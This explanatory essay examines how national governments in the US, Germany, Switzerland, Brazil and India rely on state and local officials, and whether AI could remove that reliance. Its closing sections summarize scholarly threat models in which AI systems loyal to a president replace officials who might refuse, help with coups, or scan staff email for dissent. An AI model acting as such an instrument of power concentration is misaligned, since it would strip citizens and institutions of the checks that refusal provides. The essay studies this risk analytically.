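# National dependence on state and local administrators, and whether AI could end it

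## Which national tasks state and local officials carry out

A federation, such as the United States, Germany, Switzerland, Brazil or India, divides government between a national level and states, provinces or cantons that elect their own governments. National legislatures in these countries pass laws on benefits, crime, taxes and elections, but the people who apply those laws to particular cases are often subnational administrators, meaning officials of states, provinces, counties and cities who carry out public work, including work that the national government wants done. Examples include county caseworkers, city police officers and town clerks who keep voter lists.

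Older accounts of American government, known as "dual federalism", described the national and state governments as separate layers, each with its own work. In *From Sovereignty and Process to Administration and Politics*, the legal scholar Bulman-Pozen (2014) argues that the layers are now more integrated than separate. On this account, states are "co-administrators" that carry out federal law alongside the executive branch. Bulman-Pozen also stresses that a state can side with some federal officials against others, so the national government is not a single actor. When people say that a national government depends on states, they therefore usually mean that the national executive does. A president or cabinet wants something done, but the staff who could do it answer to a governor, a mayor or a sheriff.

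### Dependence, leverage and bypass

Administrative dependence means that a national government cannot carry out a policy well without subnational administrators, though it can nearly always do something alone. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the national agency that arrests and deports people from the interior of the country, can send its own agents into any city. But finding someone in a large city takes much longer than collecting them from a jail. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center, an advocacy group that campaigns against local help for ICE, estimates in its *State Map on Immigration Enforcement* (2026) that roughly 70–75 percent of ICE's interior arrests over most of the last decade came from jails and prisons handing people over. That figure includes federal prisons, and arrests in public places have made up a larger share since 2025, but it still gives an idea of how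 much an agency with full legal authority can rely on state and local jails.

Leverage is what subnational governments can obtain or block because their refusal to cooperate would create difficulties for the national government. A sheriff who stops handing people over to ICE has leverage only as long as ICE finds it hard to catch the same people another way. The sheriff must also be free to refuse. The anticommandeering rule protects that freedom in the United States. Under this constitutional doctrine, the national government may not order states or their officials to carry out a national programme.

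Bypass means that the national government carries out a policy without the consent of a subnational government whose consent it used to need. It takes three forms, illustrated here with food aid. Substitution means that the national government does the work centrally. For example, a federal office could decide every claim, and the county welfare office could close. Monitoring leaves the work with local officials but removes their discretion. A federal system could re-examine every case overnight and fine the county each time its decision differed from the system's. This form is the easiest to overlook because the organization chart stays the same. Rerouting moves the work to another body. For example, the national government could go around a reluctant state and contract with its cities or with a payments firm.

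Bypassing state and local officials has usually been expensive because the national government lacks the staff, offices and records to do their work itself. Some writers on AI now argue that centrally controlled AI systems could cut that cost so much that national executives would no longer need these officials' cooperation. The amount of work such systems would have to take over varies considerably by country and function.

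### Who does the work in five federations

The US government relies on states for much of its work, but not for its revenue. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a national agency, collects the federal income tax without the involvement of any state office, and employers do much of the practical work. On each payday the employer deducts an estimate of the tax and sends it to the US Treasury. After the end of the year the employer reports the wages it paid, the worker files a return, and the IRS compares the two. Most states with their own income tax rely partly on the federal system, since they start their calculation from a figure on the federal return.

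German states and Swiss cantons, by contrast, collect major national taxes. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law (Federal Republic of Germany, 1949), makes state administration the general rule. Under Article 83, the Länder (the sixteen states) "execute federal laws in their own right" unless the Basic Law provides or permits otherwise. Under Article 108, national authorities handle customs duties and national excises, while state tax offices collect income tax, corporation tax and most value-added tax, including the national government's share. German employers withhold tax from wages too, but they send it to a state tax office. A national government's dependence on its states for tax collection is determined by who receives the money and who checks the returns, so withholding alone does not end it.

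Switzerland goes further. Article 128 of its 1999 constitution allows the national government to levy a direct tax of up to 11.5 percent on personal income, but the cantons assess and collect it, and they keep at least 17 percent of the gross revenue. Most Swiss citizens have no income tax withheld from their wages. They file one return with their canton, which uses it to calculate both cantonal and national tax.

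The table sets out the main arrangements for four functions. It leaves out many smaller programmes and shared tasks.

| | Tax collection | Benefits | Policing | Running elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The IRS collects national taxes, with employers withholding from wages; states collect their own | States, some of them through counties, run food aid, unemployment insurance and Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes); a national agency pays old-age pensions | Mainly city, county and state forces; national agencies cover federal crimes and borders | States and localities keep the voter rolls; counties, cities and towns run the voting and counting |
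| Germany | State tax offices collect income tax, corporation tax and most value-added tax; the national customs service collects duties and excises | Job centres, mostly joint bodies of the national employment agency and a municipality, pay basic income support; insurance funds pay pensions | Mainly state forces; a national force covers borders and railways | Municipalities keep the voter lists and staff the polling stations, under national rules |
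| Switzerland | Cantons collect the direct federal tax; a national agency collects value-added tax | Cantons and communes pay social assistance; compensation offices, many of them cantonal, pay old-age pensions | Mainly cantonal forces, with a small national police office | Cantons and communes, under national rules for the lower house |
| Brazil | The national revenue service collects national taxes; states and municipalities collect their own | Municipalities register poor families; the national government selects recipients and pays them through a national bank | Mainly state forces; the Federal Police covers federal crimes and borders | A national branch of the courts keeps the roll, runs the voting and counts |
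| India | A national department collects income tax; national and state officers share the work on the goods and services tax | For food rations, the national government supplies grain, and states identify households and oversee local ration shops | Mainly state forces, with national armed police in reserve | A national commission directs the work; state employees do most of it |

Policing is the only function that all five countries leave mainly to states or localities. India's constitution lists police among the subjects of state law, and Brazil's puts street police under state governors. In all five countries, a national government that wants something from ordinary police work, such as custody of a particular person, has to deal with state or local officers.

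Countries differ most in who runs their elections. In Brazil, a separate national court system, the Electoral Justice, registers voters, operates the voting machines and declares results. A federation can therefore hold national elections without asking governors to run them. Brazil's system still relies on state judges, who serve as the local electoral judges, and on ordinary citizens, whom the courts call up to staff the polling stations.

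State governments employ most of the people who run India's polling stations, but they have little lawful means of withholding them. Under Article 324 of the constitution, a governor must make staff available when the Election Commission asks, and those staff answer to the commission during the election. Leverage probably depends more on who can give officials orders than on who pays their salaries.

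### The scale of the work in the United States

The American national government employs far fewer people than state and local governments do. Preliminary figures for October 2026 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) show 2.68 million federal civilian employees, 5.48 million state employees and 15.18 million local employees, or nearly eight state and local employees for each federal one. However, schools and universities account for more than half of the state and local total, and teachers do not decide food-aid claims. Excluding state and local education and the federal Postal Service leaves 9.84 million state and local employees and 2.07 million federal ones, a ratio of a little under five to one.

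Even the lower ratio is only a rough guide, because it includes workers such as city bus drivers, who carry out almost no national policy. It still gives a sense of how far the national government is from being able to take over with people alone, and recent hiring has not closed that gap. The federal payroll fell by about 71,000 in the year to October 2026, while combined state and local payrolls hardly changed.

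The figures for policing are better, though they come from different years. Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison (2026), in *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023*, counted 133,798 full-time federal officers with authority to make arrests, carry firearms or both. Drug Policy Facts' *Law Enforcement Personnel in the US* reproduces an official count of 708,000 full-time sworn officers in general-purpose state and local forces in 2020, which makes the ratio a little over five to one. A same-year comparison gives a higher ratio, about seven to one. The Office of Justice Programs' *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2016* reports that about 100,000 federal officers primarily provided police protection that year, against 701,000 in general-purpose state and local forces.

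The federal officers are also specialists. Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison found 46,047 of them in Customs and Border Protection, 15,522 in the federal prison service, 14,146 in the Federal Bureau of Investigation and 12,318 in ICE. The count predates the hiring drive that ICE began in 2025. Only 9 percent of federal officers, about 12,000 nationwide, had police response or patrol as their main function. New York City's police department alone has more than twice that many officers. State and local policing is both larger and divided among many agencies. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) counted 17,541.

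Very few of those agencies exist to serve national policy. The national government mostly wants information they gather in work they would do anyway, namely that a certain person is in a certain cell. Some of this information already reaches it without anyone deciding to help. ILRC notes that ICE automatically receives notice of every person police take into custody. But the jail still decides whether to hand that person over to federal agents.

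Elections depend on local people more completely than policing does, because no national agency keeps the general voter roll or counts votes. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) covers 6,461 local election jurisdictions, which ran 95,815 voting locations with 772,433 poll workers in the 2024 general election. Between the close of registration in 2022 and its close in 2024, officials received 103.5 million registration transactions, such as new registrations and changes of address, and removed 21.3 million voters from the rolls. In 2024 they sent 66.9 million mail ballots.

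Much of voter registration already runs on computers. Motor vehicle offices supplied 32.2 percent of registration transactions, and automatic registration another 26.4 percent. But states run the motor vehicle offices, so automation has made registration easier without moving it to the national government. Polling stations still need people. Most poll workers in 2024 were over 61, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025), and 47.9 percent of jurisdictions reported significant difficulty in recruiting and keeping them, although recruitment had become easier since 2020. To staff the polls itself, the national government would have to find several hundred thousand people for a few days' work.

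### One food-aid claim, step by step

Following a single claim for food assistance shows, better than head counts do, which parts of the job a central agency or a computer could take over. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), still widely known as food stamps, gives low-income households a monthly sum on a payment card that works in food shops. The US Department of Agriculture writes the detailed rules under an act of Congress. State agencies run the programme, and about ten states, including California, New York and Ohio, leave most of the daily work to counties.

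| Step | Who does it | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The household files with the state agency or its county office | The state's eligibility system |
| Interview | A state or county caseworker, usually by telephone | The state or county case file |
| Checking records | A state or county caseworker | States hold wage and unemployment records; national agencies hold Social Security, immigration and new-hire records; employers, landlords and payroll-data firms hold much of the rest |
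| Decision | State or county staff, under national rules | The state or county case file |
| Payment | The state sets the amount and its contractor loads the card; the US Treasury supplies the money | The state holds the list of recipients and amounts; the contractor holds card transactions |
| Appeal | A state hearing officer, then the courts | The state's hearing file |
| Fraud inquiry | State or local investigators for households; the Department of Agriculture for shops | State case files for households; national files on shops and their card sales |

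Suppose a warehouse worker in Ohio, with two children, loses half her hours. She applies online for food stamps, and a county caseworker calls her. The caseworker looks up her earnings in the state's wage records, but employers report wages only once a quarter, so the records still show her old pay. The caseworker asks for recent pay slips. If she is not a citizen, the caseworker also checks her immigration status through the US Department of Homeland Security's SAVE system. The county normally has thirty days to decide, or seven if the household has almost no money.

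Some of the information the caseworker needs is not in any database. SNAP generally treats people who live together as one household if they buy food and prepare meals together. If the woman's brother sleeps on her sofa, whether his income counts can depend on whether he shares food and meals with her, and the caseworker usually finds out by asking. Software could conduct that interview, but under current federal law the staff who certify a household must be state agency personnel whom the state or county hired under merit-system rules. A central agency that automated the interview would therefore still lack the authority to approve the claim.

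The national government pays for the food, licenses the shops and holds several of the databases that caseworkers consult. State reviewers re-examine a sample of cases every month, federal reviewers recheck part of that sample, and a state with too many errors can face financial penalties. The Department of Agriculture can estimate from the sample how often Ohio gets claims wrong, but it learns nothing about most individual claims. The national role is largest in payment, but even there the Treasury's money reaches a household only after the state has sent its contractor a file with the household's account and the amount due.

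## How carrying out national policy gives states leverage

If Ohio stopped sending its payment file, households there would get no food aid, whatever Congress had voted. States rarely go that far. More often, a state keeps running the programme but in its own way, and federal officials have to decide whether to tolerate that. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009) developed a theory of this conduct in *Uncooperative Federalism*, their term for states using their role in national programmes to resist or change national policy.

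Earlier legal scholars mostly saw states in one of two ways. Some saw them as outside challengers to the national government. Others wrote about cooperative federalism, in which states administer national programmes under national rules and with national money, and tended to treat resistance as a fault in the system. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken argue that a state can serve the national government and challenge it at the same time, and that administering national programmes gives the state power.

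Much of that power comes from the national government's dependence on the states. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, citing the legal scholar Larry Kramer, argue that Congress cannot realistically "fire" the states and give their work to federal staff. The states' leverage also tends to grow. Before a programme starts, the national government can threaten to run it alone, although it often lacks the capacity. After some years, hardly anyone believes that threat, because the states have the trained staff and the expertise.

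Working with federal officials every day helps state officials too, because they learn how a programme runs and whom to call about it. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken cite research on French mayors, who have less formal autonomy than American mayors but more influence over national ministries. State officials also answer to state voters, who may have elected a governor to oppose the president. Those voters give state officials a reason to resist and a base of support that Washington does not control.

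### What states did with welfare, clean air and surveillance

Welfare is the clearest case of states changing a national policy while carrying it out. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main cash benefit for poor families until 1996. From 1962 the law let the national government waive some of its rules so that states could experiment, and by 1996 forty-six states had waivers. Wisconsin and Michigan used theirs to redesign the program. Wisconsin's "Work Not Welfare" project, for example, required recipients to look for work and ended their payments after two years. In the 1996 welfare law, Congress adopted most of what the two states' governors wanted. This is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of leverage, because the national executive granted the waivers and some of its own officials wanted the same changes.

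States come closer to having leverage under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air-quality standards, and states write plans to meet them. If a plan falls short, the EPA may impose its own. This is a federal fallback, a legal provision under which the national government runs a programme itself where a state declines to. In a dispute over vehicle inspections, the EPA insisted that drivers take their cars to central stations that only ran tests. Several states refused to submit plans, and others set up ineffective schemes. The EPA gave way to California, which wanted to let repair garages test cars as well, and then had to offer every other state the same terms. The agency never used its legal power to take over, which Bulman-Pozen and Gerken attribute to a lack of capacity.

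California has also pushed for stricter rules than the federal government's. The Clean Air Act lets it ask the EPA for permission to set its own vehicle standards, which other states may copy, and the EPA has generally adopted similar standards a few years later. But the EPA can refuse, as it did in 2008 when California sought to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

The third example is the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the national government's surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. Eight states passed resolutions against it, and five of them declared that they would not help enforce the parts they thought unconstitutional. Alaska, for instance, told its agencies not to record or share library, medical or financial records without reasonable suspicion of a crime. The resolutions show that states were willing to refuse, but Bulman-Pozen and Gerken concede that the secrecy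 around the Act makes the effect of this resistance nearly impossible to measure. Congress later renewed the Act and made many of the disputed powers permanent.

A state can weaken national law even when it has no formal role in a national programme. State and local officers made roughly 99 percent of marijuana arrests in the period Bulman-Pozen and Gerken describe. When thirteen states dropped their penalties for medical use, the national ban stayed in force, but federal agents could prosecute only a small share of the people who broke it.

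### Why some scholars value this resistance

Bulman-Pozen and Gerken think that resistance of this kind is often worth having, though they leave open how much of it is best. Officials in Washington can ignore a governor's speech more easily than a state that uses national money to undercut a national statute, particularly if other states start asking for the same treatment. A state that runs a programme differently also produces a working example, which is more persuasive than a prediction. It also gets a second chance to contest a policy after losing the vote in Congress, often on practical details that Congress never discussed.

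Bulman-Pozen and Gerken also answer the complaint that shared programmes leave voters unsure whom to blame. They argue that when state and national officials disagree, each side has a motive to publicize the other's mistakes, and people who dislike a policy can petition a second office. The argument is plausible, but they say most of the empirical questions are still open.

As a thought experiment, they argue that a court that valued this kind of dissent above everything else should drop the anticommandeering rule and let the national government order states to run its programmes. Most defenders of the states would not go that far. Their reasoning is that a state that can't quietly decline to take part must fight the policy on its merits. They acknowledge the objection that states would give up bargaining power. For leverage, at least, the objection seems right, because a sheriff who may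 lawfully refuse a request is in a stronger position than one who can only carry out an order slowly.

States' discretion within national programmes lasts only as long as the national government allows it, and close monitoring could end it.

### State officials as a brake on authoritarian rule

Bulman-Pozen and Gerken mostly wrote about ordinary policy disputes. In *Federalism for the Worst Case*, Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020) ask how much protection state officials would provide if an elected president tried to rule as an autocrat. They start with how elected leaders in other countries have dismantled democracy. These leaders usually keep holding elections, but they take control of the courts, police, prosecutors and election offices and use them to protect allies and harass opponents. In Hungary, the Fidesz party rewrote the electoral laws and packed the constitutional court after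 winning a single election.

In the United States, most people who carry out national policy hold state or local jobs, and the president cannot appoint or dismiss them. Anyone who wanted to rig a national election through the people who run it would have to win over or defeat officials in thousands of local offices. Police who answer to mayors and governors are also harder to turn against protesters across the country than a national police force would be.

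Prosecutors and judges are just as dispersed. Landau and colleagues count about 78,000 staff in state prosecutors' offices in 2007, compared with about 11,400 in federal prosecutors' offices. In 2010, states had more than 11,600 judges in their main trial and appeal courts, while there were 860 federal judgeships. A presidential pardon does not cover state crimes, so a president's allies could still face charges in state court.

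Landau and colleagues claim only that all this would slow a takeover. They expect a president with enough determination, time and support in Congress would probably succeed. But the delay could give an opposition time to regroup, or last until an election that the president's side loses. They think some states would resist, if only out of party rivalry, because the opposition party nearly always governs many states.

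Some scholars disagree with much of the writing on cooperative federalism about which state powers matter most. They argue that the national government can take back work it has delegated, so a state's role in food aid would be little protection in a crisis. State courts, police forces and election offices are more secure because the states' authority over them does not come from the national government.

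The law only partly protects the states. Landau and colleagues note that constitutional doctrine since the 1930s has put few barriers in the way of a much larger national government. They attribute the survival of state institutions partly to entrenched norms and partly to the "enormous and wasteful expense" of duplicating them. If AI made central administration cheap, as some writers expect, much of that expense would disappear, though the norms might not.

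The legal scholars Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg are less confident that federalism helps, because states can adopt anti-democratic rules themselves and those rules can spread. Landau and colleagues reply that the rules would spread slowly from state to state and that states governed by the opposition would refuse to adopt them. This is a fair answer about speed, but it doesn't help voters in the states that adopt the rules. The worst-case argument also relies on constitutional design and a few foreign cases, which give no estimate of how long a delay would last.

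### How the national government can use the same dependence

Huq returned to the subject with Zachary Clopton during Donald Trump's second term, in *Agonistic Federalism* (2026). They use the title phrase for a style of conflict in which the national government and the states treat each other as partisan enemies and ignore customary and legal limits. Each side wants the power to decide, beyond any particular policy. They find earlier examples in the disputes over tariffs and fugitive slaves before the Civil War.

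Huq and Clopton start from the same facts as Bulman-Pozen and Gerken. States and the national government run programmes together under fairly loose rules, and money flows from the centre to the states. Huq and Clopton argue that a hostile executive can turn this arrangement against the states by using the money to make demands. The executive has a lot of money to withhold, since federal transfers to state and local governments came to roughly 18 percent of federal spending in 2023.

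In April 2025 the Department of Agriculture paused grants to Maine, including money for feeding low-income children, because of the state's policy on transgender athletes. The administration also threatened to end all federal funding for Maine's public schools and demanded an apology from the governor. None of this concerned how Maine ran its meal programmes. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the administration froze or cancelled about $27.2 billion meant for Democratic-leaning states, compared with $739 million for Republican-leaning ones.

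The national government can also withdraw services that states cannot easily replace. After staff cuts at the National Weather Service in 2025, local offices in Kentucky could not keep up round-the-clock coverage when tornadoes struck in May. Huq and Clopton accept that this is a borderline case of conflict with states. The administration refused disaster aid to Democratic-leaning Washington and, at least at first, to Republican-leaning Arkansas, so some of these decisions look more like cost-cutting than pressure. A clearer case of pressure came in January 2025, when the president suggested that California would get help with the Los Angeles wildfires only if it passed a voter identification law.

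The threat of prosecution puts more direct pressure on state officials. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that it might charge state and local officials who obstructed immigration enforcement, and singled out a New York sheriff who had declined to keep holding a man for federal agents. An official who risks a criminal trial is less free to refuse to cooperate, even if the charge would eventually fail.

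It is harder to tell how much these methods achieved. Courts blocked several of the funding threats, in one case because the executive may not withhold grants that Congress has already allocated. The administration still made similar threats elsewhere after losing in court. Huq and Clopton's examples are better evidence of what the executive demanded than of how often states gave in. Huq and Clopton disclose that they have advised state and local governments on some of the legal questions they discuss.

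Bulman-Pozen and Gerken wrote in 2009 that states too short of money to turn down a federal offer have no power to bargain. More than half the states declined federal funds for workplace safety programmes, and Arizona at first stayed out of Medicaid. But declining to join a programme is much easier than giving up money that already pays for school meals. Years of running a programme together probably make each government more dependent on the other, and the advantage goes to whichever could cope better if the arrangement ended.

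### What dependence costs residents

Residents can lose out even when both governments keep to the law, for instance when benefits differ between states. Under the AFDC waivers, a family subject to Wisconsin's two-year limit could lose its payments while a family in the same position in another state kept them. Another Wisconsin scheme cut a family's grant if a child skipped school. People disagree about whether such differences are useful experiments or unfair treatment, but the families could not choose which rules applied to them.

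Local obstruction of national rights has done far more damage. In the Jim Crow era, southern states used their control of elections and courts to deny Black citizens rights guaranteed by the national constitution, and in the 1950s and 1960s they organized "massive resistance" to national civil rights enforcement. Landau and colleagues acknowledge that the national government would have had a more realistic chance of dealing with such violations if it could have given orders to state officials. The rule against such orders, which protects states from an autocratic president, therefore also protected repressive states.

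Bulman-Pozen and Gerken's idea of dissent can also include such cases. They say a southern state seeking exemption from desegregation law could count as a dissenter if its request amounted to a challenge to the national policy. They do not claim that dissent is always desirable. Still, anyone who wants to preserve state leverage as a safeguard has to accept that some states will use it against their own residents.

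Dependence on the states also has everyday drawbacks. Landau and colleagues mention critics who blame scattered election administration for errors and unequal access to the vote, and others who think the anticommandeering rule weakens the response to disasters.

### A simple bargaining model

Some arithmetic helps to show what would increase or reduce a state's leverage. The model below is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers.

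Suppose that the national government wants to apply a new rule to food-aid claims. Let V be the value of the policy to the national government if officials carried it out perfectly. With the states' help, the national government achieves a share a of that value and pays a cost c, mainly for grants and supervision. Without the states it achieves a share b and pays a cost k for the staff, offices and records that it lacks. Leverage is the difference between the two results:

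Leverage = (aV − c) − (bV − k), and never below zero.

If V = 100, a = 0.9, c = 10, b = 0.4 and k = 30, working with the states is worth 90 − 10 = 80 to the national government, and acting alone is worth 40 − 30 = 10. The national government should therefore be willing to make concessions worth up to 70 to keep the states' cooperation. The table keeps V, a and c fixed and changes only what the national government can do alone.

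| Situation | b | k | Value of acting alone | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.4 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| AI does part of the work | 0.7 | 15 | 55 | 25 |
| AI does nearly all of it | 0.95 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| AI is cheap, but cannot do one essential step | 0.5 | 5 | 45 | 35 |

The formula can also be written as (a − b)V + (k − c), which separates the gap in results from the gap in cost. Without AI, the gap in results contributes 50 and the gap in cost contributes 20. If AI made central administration cheaper but no better, so that k fell to 5 and b stayed at 0.4, leverage would still be 45. With k at 5, leverage would reach zero once b rose to 0.85, so a central system could end the states' leverage while still performing slightly below their 0.9.

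The last row of the table is probably the most important. It covers a policy with a step that the national government cannot carry out itself, such as certifying a household for food aid, which the law reserves for state or county staff. If the national government can achieve at most half of the policy's value without that step, the states' leverage stays at 35 when acting alone costs 5, and it would be 30 even if acting alone cost nothing. A system that automates nine steps out of ten may therefore leave the states with much of their leverage if the tenth is essential.

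States can use leverage without openly refusing, as they did over vehicle inspections. In the model, a state lowers *a* by doing the work badly. Without AI, *a* could fall from 0.9 to 0.2 before the national government would do better alone. With AI doing part of the work, *a* could fall only to 0.65. Even AI that falls well short of replacing state officials could therefore take away much of this leverage.

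The formula can overstate the states' leverage. If acting alone costs more than it achieves, the national government will drop the policy instead, so leverage cannot exceed aV − c. With V at 50 and no AI, for instance, the formula gives 45, but the real limit is 35. The model also treats the states as one body, but a small state that refuses alone does much less harm to the national government than fifty states refusing together.

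The larger omission, which Huq and Clopton's argument addresses, is what the state loses by refusing. Suppose a state would pay 20 to avoid applying the rule, but the national government can withhold grants worth 50 to it. Refusing leaves the state 30 worse off, so it will probably comply, even though its calculated leverage is 70. If courts block four out of five such cuts, the expected loss of grants falls to 10 and refusing becomes worthwhile. Changes in law and funding can therefore reduce or increase a state's leverage while the technology stays the same.

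The analysis also leaves out time, which the worst-case argument depends on. A central system that would take six years to eliminate states' leverage is of little use to a president who faces elections in two years.

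## The argument that AI could end this dependence

A president with two years until the next election can only use AI systems that exist already or soon will. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argued that such systems are enough to transform the presidency. Rozenshtein named five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. AI-driven threats could justify emergency powers that never lapse. Automated surveillance could allow near-total enforcement of the law. Government messages could swamp public debate, and security operations could become too fast and opaque for Congress or the courts to oversee. Finally, the president could control the national bureaucracy in detail.

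The arguments about enforcement and the bureaucracy matter most for state and local officials, though Rozenshtein did not apply them to states.

### Near-total enforcement

Governments have always had more rules than they could enforce. Prosecutors choose cases, agencies decide which violations to pursue, and police officers let some offenses go. The US Supreme Court has accepted this as unavoidable and presumes that courts can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, because agencies have to divide limited resources.

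Rozenshtein argues that leniency becomes a choice once a government can detect every violation. In his example, the Department of Homeland Security builds a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues an enforcement order for each person. ICE officers then carry out millions of orders without setting any priorities.

The US constitution requires the president to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed", and presidents have cited a lack of resources to explain partial enforcement. If AI removed that constraint, a president could argue that full enforcement is allowed, or even required. Treating identical violations identically might also satisfy the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. But Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases, so enforcing every law fully would punish people more than Congress intended.

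Some scholars would welcome less discretion for frontline officials. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) summarizes an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automating these officials' work makes people freer and more equal, because they no longer depend on an official's arbitrary will. The history of southern voter registration partly supports this argument. However, whoever writes the rules for an automated system still has discretion, and a national executive that writes them for every county can spread a mistake or a prejudice nationwide.

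State police limit what national law can achieve by not enforcing it, as with marijuana. Near-total enforcement would remove that limit, but Rozenshtein's evidence is mostly about finding and analysing information. He cites, for example, a Defense Department video-analysis project in which 20 people using AI did work that had required 2,000. In the visa example, human officers still make the arrests, and a list of millions of names would include far more people than ICE's officers could arrest.

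### Control of the national bureaucracy

Under the theory of the "unitary executive", the president holds all national executive power and must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has increasingly accepted this theory. Rozenshtein argues that the main obstacle to this control has been practical, since one person cannot follow what nearly three million employees are doing. Employees can delay an order or misread it, and often don't know what the president wants.

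AI could change this in stages, starting with monitoring. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge whether employees' work was essential, based on their accounts of their week. Rozenshtein expects that similar tools could search all official email for signs of dissent.

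The next stage is to train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and use it to review every memo and draft rule. Presidents have time to form views on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but a model could supply a presidential "opinion" on a wetlands permit or an organic food label. Staff could check a sample of these opinions with the president from time to time. The email episode shows that an administration was willing to try the monitoring, but it is little evidence of whether a model could predict a president's wishes well enough to run an agency.

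DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, replied in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that the larger gain would come from moving information up to the president. DiNapoli imagines a single model for the president's own use, fed by AI agents that draw on each department's data. Neither author discusses states, but DiNapoli's version seems easier to extend to them. A president can't install a preference model in a county welfare office, but a national system that obtained the county's case files could check every decision in them. DiNapoli adds that the law would limit the data such a model could use, for example through the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

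### Governments that need fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider more powerful AI in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and public administration, and robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can leak a plan or decline to carry it out. A leader who replaced these people with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer face that resistance. In one scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and has it prioritize presidential directives, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

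Two of their points apply readily to federations. First, governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let leaders use them, perhaps only against opponents. The EPA's unused power to take over vehicle inspections is a good example. Second, loyal AI would be especially dangerous in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. The authors don't think any of this is inevitable. They expect pressure for government AI to obey the law, and they recommend rules against using it for partisan ends.

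Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, raise a similar worry without assuming that anyone is trying to seize power. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. They draw a comparison with "rentier states", countries whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

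AI could put other governments in the same position if taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages and AI systems took over policing and administration. Elections might continue but have less effect on what the government did. Kulveit and colleagues think governments would adopt AI anyway, because it is cheaper and rival countries are adopting it. AI systems would also appeal to leaders because, if successfully controlled, they do not form "independent power bases".

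A state government has more independent power than a civil servant because it has its own voters, taxes and courts. It would keep these even if a national system took over its caseworkers' jobs. The oil comparison suggests that a national government that needed the states less would gradually give them less attention, but we can't use it to predict when any particular refusal would stop working.

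### Extending the argument to states

None of these three works extends the argument to state and local administrators. Rozenshtein's lecture is about the national bureaucracy and mentions state police only as users of a facial recognition service. A later interview, Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, has the same focus. Davidson and colleagues list outsiders who should have access to powerful AI so that no small group monopolizes it. The list includes legislators, journalists and foreign governments, but no state or local governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses the word "states" to mean countries.

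O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) come closest to making this argument in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. They call AI a "centralizing technology" because it is easier to bring data centres and AI models under one authority than the skills of millions of people. They also argue that officials refuse orders because the law protects those who won't break it, a later president may prosecute those who do, and many have moral limits of their own. AI systems would have none of these reasons by default. But the authors want to strengthen the checks provided by Congress, the courts and watchdogs inside the executive branch, and they discuss states only as governments that might misuse AI themselves.

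No author seems to have published the full argument about states, so it has to be put together from these parts:

1. A state or local official's refusal matters because the national government lacks the labour to do the work itself.
2. AI can supply that labour cheaply and in whatever quantity the work requires.
3. The national government can also obtain the data, the legal authority and the physical presence that the work requires.
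4. Refusal therefore stops mattering, and the leverage that came from it disappears.

A president can already give orders to most national officials, and AI would make those orders more effective. The argument is different for state officials, because a president has no such authority over a sheriff. But American law allows the national government to act without the sheriff. According to Just Security, a legal publication, judges who upheld the anticommandeering rule in cases from the first Trump administration also reasoned that the national government could enforce federal law itself. The rule therefore protects states well while it is impractical for the national government to enforce the law alone, but would protect them much less if AI made that easy.

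The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states to resist national power, cites James Madison's prediction in *Federalist* No. 46 that one state's refusal to cooperate would create difficulties for the national government, and that several states refusing together would seriously obstruct it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly argues that cities today can restrain federal agents in joint police operations by setting conditions for taking part and leaving if the agents reject them. Neither source shows that refusal works because it withholds labour. Madison's prediction would also hold if national leaders simply wanted to avoid a fight.

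The claim that AI can supply the labour is partly a forecast. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes predictions that AI may soon be able to do the vast majority of tasks people now do in public bodies. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI companies could run millions or billions of human-level systems by 2030, if those systems used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Governments would also have to adopt such systems. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch worked, and that governments are usually slow to adopt software.

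The third premise is the hardest to satisfy, because a single task may need data, authority and physical presence. For the Ohio food-aid claim, the missing requirement is authority. ICE has the authority to make an immigration arrest but needs officers at the scene.

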